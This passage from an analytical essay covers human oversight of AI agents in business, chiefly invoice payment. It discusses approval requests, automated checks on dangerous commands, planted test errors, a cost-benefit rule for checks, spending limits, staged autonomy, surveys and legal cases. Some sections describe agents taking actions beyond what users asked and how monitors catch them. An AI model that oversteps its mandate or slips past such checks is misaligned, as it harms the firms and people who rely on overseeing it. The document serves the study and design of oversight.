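Yan (2026) tested one way to reduce approval requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people with no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had an AI model review them. A third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask, or never do it.

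The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than people who had to review every action. The difference was 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The group with rules let through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or 60%. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and 133 of the 148 actions went ahead because a person approved them when asked.

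So people postponed their decisions and then made them badly. It is unclear why they approved more than the group that saw every request, because the groups' arrangements differed in several ways. The experiment is good evidence that standing rules don't guarantee better decisions, but eighteen requests are too few to exhaust most people, so it hardly tests whether the rules would help somebody who faces hundreds of requests a day.

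Anthropic went further and replaced most approval requests with an automated check. In its experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It caught 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people caught only six that it had missed. These figures are impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

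### Previews of consequences

A reviewer also needs to understand what she is approving. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reviewers would be less likely to approve a request carelessly if it listed the files about to be deleted, or if it labelled a payment "new account, changed this morning, not yet confirmed by phone".

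Some products let people do more than approve or reject an agent's action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. Neither source measures whether people catch more errors this way. Yan's approval requests described each action without recommending approval, and people still approved many they should have refused, so a clear description does not by itself prevent mistaken approvals.

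Another option is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the agent's. The clerk might look up the supplier's account and enter its last four digits, and the payment would go ahead only if they matched the agent's. In experiments with AI that gives advice, forcing people to think this way has reduced their reliance on wrong answers, according to Mitchell and colleagues, but there are signs that people dislike it.

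### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. A firm could plant a few false invoices among the agent's requests and count how many its staff refuse. It could then tell whether a reviewer who approves 97% of requests has an excellent agent or has stopped reading, which it can't tell from approval records. Hsu and colleagues want banks to provide evidence that reviewers really consider the requests they approve, and this test could supply it.

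Anthropic's experiment shows that planting errors works with agents, at least for measurement. A firm would need to plant many errors to learn much about one person. If she catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. With 240 planted errors over a year, the margin would shrink to about six points either way. The firm also has to make sure nobody pays a planted invoice, as Anthropic did by changing only the words on the screen.

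Planted errors might also keep people alert by giving them something to reject more often. But staff could learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at spotting real fraud. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

### Rotation, breaks and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. These proposals draw on research into vigilance and drone supervision, not on trials with agents. A firm could test breaks fairly easily by planting errors. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and 5% after 50 requests, the firm could see whether a 15-minute break brings the rate back up, though at best it would return to 17%.

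Practice would take longer to evaluate, but it needn't take up much of the clerks' time. Processing a random 5% of the firm's invoices by hand would mean 100 invoices and 25 hours a month, out of the 435 hours the agent was supposed to save. The clerks would see ordinary invoices again as well as disputed ones. Nobody can yet say whether 5% is enough to keep their skills from fading. Even if it isn't, the agent could process the same invoices without paying them, and the firm could compare the results to estimate how often the agent goes wrong and how many errors the firm had been missing.

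## How much of a workflow to automate

Once a firm has estimated how often its agent goes wrong and how many of those errors its staff catch, it can work out which actions are worth checking. A check pays for itself when:

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided

Suppose an agent gets 2% of payments wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones, and each check costs €5 in staff time. If the firm never recovers a wrong payment, checking a €4,000 payment saves 0.02 × 0.7 × €4,000 = €56 on average, far more than the check costs. Checking a €100 refund saves only €1.40, so the firm should let the agent pay it unchecked. A check breaks even at a payment of about €357.

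If a better agent gets only 0.2% of payments wrong, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees a mistake, catches only half of the errors, checking the €4,000 payment saves €4 on average. That is slightly less than the check costs, and the break-even point rises to €5,000.

The check is no longer worth making because the reviewer catches fewer errors than before. If she still caught 70% of them, it would save €5.60 and remain worthwhile. The firm could either drop the check or improve it so that she catches more errors or needs less time.

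The loss a check avoids often differs from the amount of the payment. If the bank usually recovers half of a misdirected payment, the €56 falls to €28. A check can also have costs beyond the reviewer's time. If waiting for review makes one payment in four miss a 2% discount for paying early, each check on a €4,000 payment costs another €20 on average. The check would still be worth making with the first agent, but not with the second.

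An average error rate can also hide which payments most need checking. Suppose 1% of the better agent's payments go to an account that recently changed, and 10% of those are wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 0.2%. But at €4,000 a payment, a check that catches half the errors saves an average of €200 on a payment to a changed account and only €2 on any other. Even if each call costs €50, the firm should phone the supplier about every changed account, but not about the other payments.

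### Rare, very large losses

The rule compares averages, so it can be a poor guide to losses a firm could not survive. Suppose one payment in a million sets off a fault that costs €5 million, and a reviewer would catch it half the time. A check then saves €2.50 on average, so under the rule the firm should not pay €5 for one. But a firm that makes 2,000 payments a month without checks makes 240,000 in ten years and has about a 21% chance of suffering the fault at least once. If it has €3 million in reserves, the fault would bankrupt it despite the money it saved on checks.

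Checking every payment would cost €120,000 a year and still leave an 11% chance of bankruptcy over the decade. A daily limit of €200,000, enforced by the bank, would cost very little and keep a single day's loss within what the firm can afford. Someone would have to lift the limit on the few days when the firm owes more.

The firm also has no good way to measure a one-in-a-million risk. If it has made 24,000 payments in a year without the fault, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 8,000. At that rate, a check would save over €300. So even after a year without the fault, a check could be worth sixty times its cost or almost nothing. For losses of this size, a firm should first decide how much it can afford to lose and set a limit to match.

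### Limits, staging and sampling

A limit on speed caps losses much as a limit on amount does. If an agent can send at most €5,000 an hour to new accounts, and the firm can always stop it within three hours, it can misdirect at most €15,000. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, because four wrong payments of €1,000 do as much harm as one of €4,000.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that firms write down in advance which actions a system of agents may take and where it must stop for a person. One program then controls how the system can change while it runs, and another screens the agents' interactions with tools, data and each other. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype to show that the main mechanisms work, but it does not show that they prevent losses in a real firm.

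A firm can also delay the part of an action that it can't undo. The agent might prepare payments in the morning and the bank might release them at five, so that anyone who spots a problem in the afternoon can cancel them. If this prevents 80% of the losses from wrong payments, the expected loss from a wrong €4,000 payment falls to €800, and separately checking a payment of that size saves about €11 instead of €56. For changes to records, Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together.

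A firm that lets most payments go out unchecked still needs to know how often they are wrong, which it can estimate by checking a random sample. Few of these checks would save more than they cost under the rule, but they provide the error rate used in the rule. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen payments, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. So 300 payments without an error suggest a rate below 1%, and 1,500 suggest one below 0.2%.

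This assumes that the reviewer would notice every error. If she catches only half, she needs 3,000 clean payments to show the same 0.2%, which would take two and a half years at 100 a month. The agent's vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then. The firm should therefore check sampled payments much more thoroughly than routine approvals, for example by having a clerk process each invoice again from scratch. It can also run each new version of the agent on thousands of old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. That takes an afternoon, but old invoices won't include the newest frauds, and the agent can't write to suppliers about them and get real answers.

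Outside the sample, the reviewer should see mainly exceptions. Singapore's framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour by the agent, and a limit the user has set. A firm that applies all four broadly may send its reviewer more cases than she can handle. If she has time for 20 checks a day, she should make the 20 with the highest expected savings. A check that costs €5 and would save €10 is then a poor use of her time if it displaces one that would save €30.

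### Autonomy that an agent earns

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, includes human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. It assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of them. It therefore recommends that firms require human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Firms can combine prior approval with live monitoring, batch review, and AI systems that help people supervise. They can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable, rather than granting it autonomy by default.

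A payables agent might start by drafting payments while clerks process the same invoices separately. After 300 correct drafts in a row, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, the rule then requires checks only on payments above about €714, and the agent can make smaller ones alone. After 1,500 correct payments in a row, that threshold could rise to about €3,600. Changed accounts would still need a phone call, and the daily limit would stay in place.

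The firm should also decide in advance what would make it reduce the agent's autonomy. Otherwise it will make that decision just after an incident, when managers may overreact, or after months of good results, when nobody wants to slow the agent down. A new model should have less autonomy until it has passed the tests, because the existing track record comes from the old model.

The research and advisory firm Gartner also recommends matching controls to autonomy, and sets out four levels in IT-Online's *Uniform governance across AI agents will lead to their failure* (2026). An agent that only reads documents needs little more than restricted access, usage logs and basic testing. One that acts alone also needs continuous monitoring, a fast way to reverse its actions, a "circuit breaker" that halts it when it crosses a threshold, and someone clearly answerable for its behaviour. Gartner warns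 that strict controls on simple agents encourage staff to build their own in secret, and that loose controls on autonomous agents allow real damage.

### What firms let agents do

Most large companies are still at an early stage of this process. In a November 2026 study of large American firms by the research and news company PYMNTS, 89% used AI agents in some form, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks, either with approval or alone, so the share that would let an agent act alone is probably smaller.

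An earlier survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion found even more caution. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* reports that none of these companies fully allowed agents to act autonomously. Every wholesaler and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up.

A firm can use AI heavily without giving it much freedom. In the November study, 46% of the companies that used AI most had it process and reconcile invoices, compared with 26% of those that used it least. The heaviest users were also twice as likely to report revenue growth above 15%, though PYMNTS cautions that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. Fast-growing companies may have more money to spend on AI.

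Another survey seems to contradict these results. *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), from SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting agents to company data and systems, reports that 77% of 1,000 IT decision-makers said agents had, or would have, full or extensive access to the data and systems they needed. Both results could be accurate, because some respondents were describing agents they did not yet have, and an agent with access to every invoice may still not be allowed to pay any of them.

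In a survey published in August 2026, 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them (Deloitte, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning*, 2026). But 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than agents working alone. Many leaders apparently expect to relax approvals but keep people in the workflow.

### What accuracy does not settle

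An agent can process every document correctly and still do the wrong thing because nobody wrote down what it needed to know. For example, a clerk may hold an invoice that matches the order because they remember that the supplier agreed by phone to take back a broken pump. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, that people never state much of what they know, and that some of this knowledge is lost whenever they pass work on. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the phone call left no record. The firm has to change how its staff work, for example by having them note such agreements on the order.

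In other cases, the firm hasn't decided what the right action is. For example, the finance director may want to pay suppliers as late as the contract allows, to keep cash in the bank, while the purchasing manager wants to pay small suppliers early, because they give priority to customers who do. A clerk who knows both managers can settle this case by case, but an agent needs an instruction, and the firm can't measure the agent's error rate without one. Writing the instruction may force the two managers into an argument they had avoided for years. That might be good for the firm, but the agent can't do it for them.

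Some customers also want to deal with a person, however good the AI's answer is. In the job-interview experiment, about one applicant in twenty ended the interview because the interviewer was an AI. Someone disputing a fraudulent charge or booking a flight to a funeral may care more about having a person listen than about getting a quick reply. When customers leave for this reason, a firm can count some of the effect as a loss in the checking rule, but it may have trouble measuring that loss because people who give up on a machine often don't explain why.

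### Who answers for a mistake

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

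The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly if an agent had sold the ticket and refused the refund itself. Better accuracy would make such disputes rarer, but the firm would still pay for those that occurred. A firm should therefore include compensation and legal costs when it estimates the loss from an error to decide what to check.

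Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally count, but one that interviews applicants probably would. A high-risk system's design must let people understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

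For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. Having someone watch the agent may be enough, if they can actually stop it in time. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

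### Firms that changed course

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff, customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept its AI assistant, which it said later that year was doing the work of 853 staff. Klarna had therefore changed its mind about how many people it needed alongside the AI. Its early figures measured speed and repeat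 enquiries, and these may look good even when customers with difficult problems are unhappy.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", which leaves the cause unclear. On the union's account, the bank had measured the calls the system took but overlooked the work left for staff.

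AskHR, IBM's system for its own employees, has lasted much longer. The company has used it since the late 2010s to answer questions on topics such as leave and to carry out routine tasks such as producing employment letters. IBM reports that AskHR resolves 94% of common questions, and human advisers deal with the rest. Most of these tasks are frequent and governed by written policy, and mistakes are easy to correct, so the checking rule would favour automating them. IBM also sells the software behind AskHR, so it has a reason to describe the system favourably.

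We can't tell from three well-known companies how often such projects succeed. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank attracted attention partly because they had publicized their job savings. A firm that waited to cut staff until the agent had handled a busy season would have had fewer job cuts to reverse.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner (2025) predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk control. It said many projects were driven by hype and some did not need agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

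Gartner has stood by its forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027, which is still more than a year away. The forecast is the headline of DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese report on a talk about choosing agents that a Gartner analyst gave in Tokyo in August 2026.

In SnapLogic's survey, 54% of IT decision-makers said their firms had abandoned AI projects because the value was unclear. This does not confirm Gartner's forecast, because the survey counts firms and the forecast counts projects. If every firm had ten projects and each had a 7.5% chance of being dropped, about 54% of firms would have dropped at least one. The survey's headline also refers to "agentic" projects, but the finding covers AI projects of any kind.

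A newer Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives suggests that many AI projects disappoint. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports that only about one AI use in five succeeds, and that 13% of the executives said their organisation had gained significant or transformational value from AI. Firms may keep paying for disappointing systems, since only 31% had rules for deciding when a trial should not go into regular use, and only 17% had rules for abandoning systems already in use. Half of the people in SnapLogic's survey felt pressure to keep investing in agents even when their value was hard to prove.

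The share of projects cancelled could stay below 40% even if most projects don't pay for themselves. Executives who had rules for when to stop a project were more than twice as likely as those without them to be in the group Gartner considers most successful. The rules may help, or well-run firms may just be more likely to have them.

Some of Gartner's reasons have held up better than others. Cost remains a problem, since 64% of the people SnapLogic surveyed reported moderate or significant overspending on agents. But Gartner also argued in 2025 that the models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals, and they have improved a lot since. A company whose trials failed with an early model therefore has reason to test again with a newer one, using the same stopping rule.

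In May 2026 Gartner (2026) also forecast that by 2027 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents after incidents exposed gaps in their controls. This seems hard to reconcile with the PYMNTS results. If only 20% of large firms let agents complete tasks at all, many more would have to grant agents autonomy before 40% could take it away. Gartner may mean 40% of the firms that have autonomous agents. Demoting an agent isn't always a failure, since a firm that widens autonomy in stages should expect to reverse a step now and then.

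### Where the boundary could move

Advocates of fuller automation can accept the checking rule but argue that its numbers will change, and some surely will. At an error rate of 0.2%, a person who catches half the errors for €5 a check is worth using only on payments above €5,000. An automatic check that catches as many for €0.05 is worth using on any payment above €50. Cheaper automatic checks should therefore lead firms to check more payments overall but have people check fewer of them.

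If the automatic check instead caught 80% of errors, 0.04% of payments would still be wrong. A reviewer who caught half of those would justify the €5 cost of her check only on payments above €25,000. But the errors that get past the software may also be the hardest for her to see. If she caught only a fifth of them, the threshold would rise to €62,500 because her check would be less useful, even though the remaining payments would be no safer. The firm would then need to find another way to detect those errors.

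Unstated knowledge may also become less of an obstacle. Imas and colleagues note that copies of the same AI model can pass on their entire working record, whereas people pass on summaries. If agents handled a supplier from the first order, fewer agreements would exist only in a clerk's memory, although even perfectly coordinated agents would not know about an unrecorded conversation between two people. This is a possibility in their model, not a forecast. They also cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they lost information, worked at cross-purposes or checked each other's work badly.

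Customers' preferences could change too, as people get used to AI agents or come to prefer them for embarrassing questions. A firm can track this by offering a choice and counting how many customers ask for a person, as long as it doesn't hide that option.

Responsibility will be harder to transfer than tasks. Insurers might eventually cover losses that agents cause, but the Singapore Consensus describes methods for pricing those losses as still at an early stage. Insurance would also pay only for the damage. Even if an agent never misread an invoice, someone would still have to decide whether the firm pays its small suppliers early or keeps the cash. If a supplier went bankrupt while waiting for payment, it would blame the firm.
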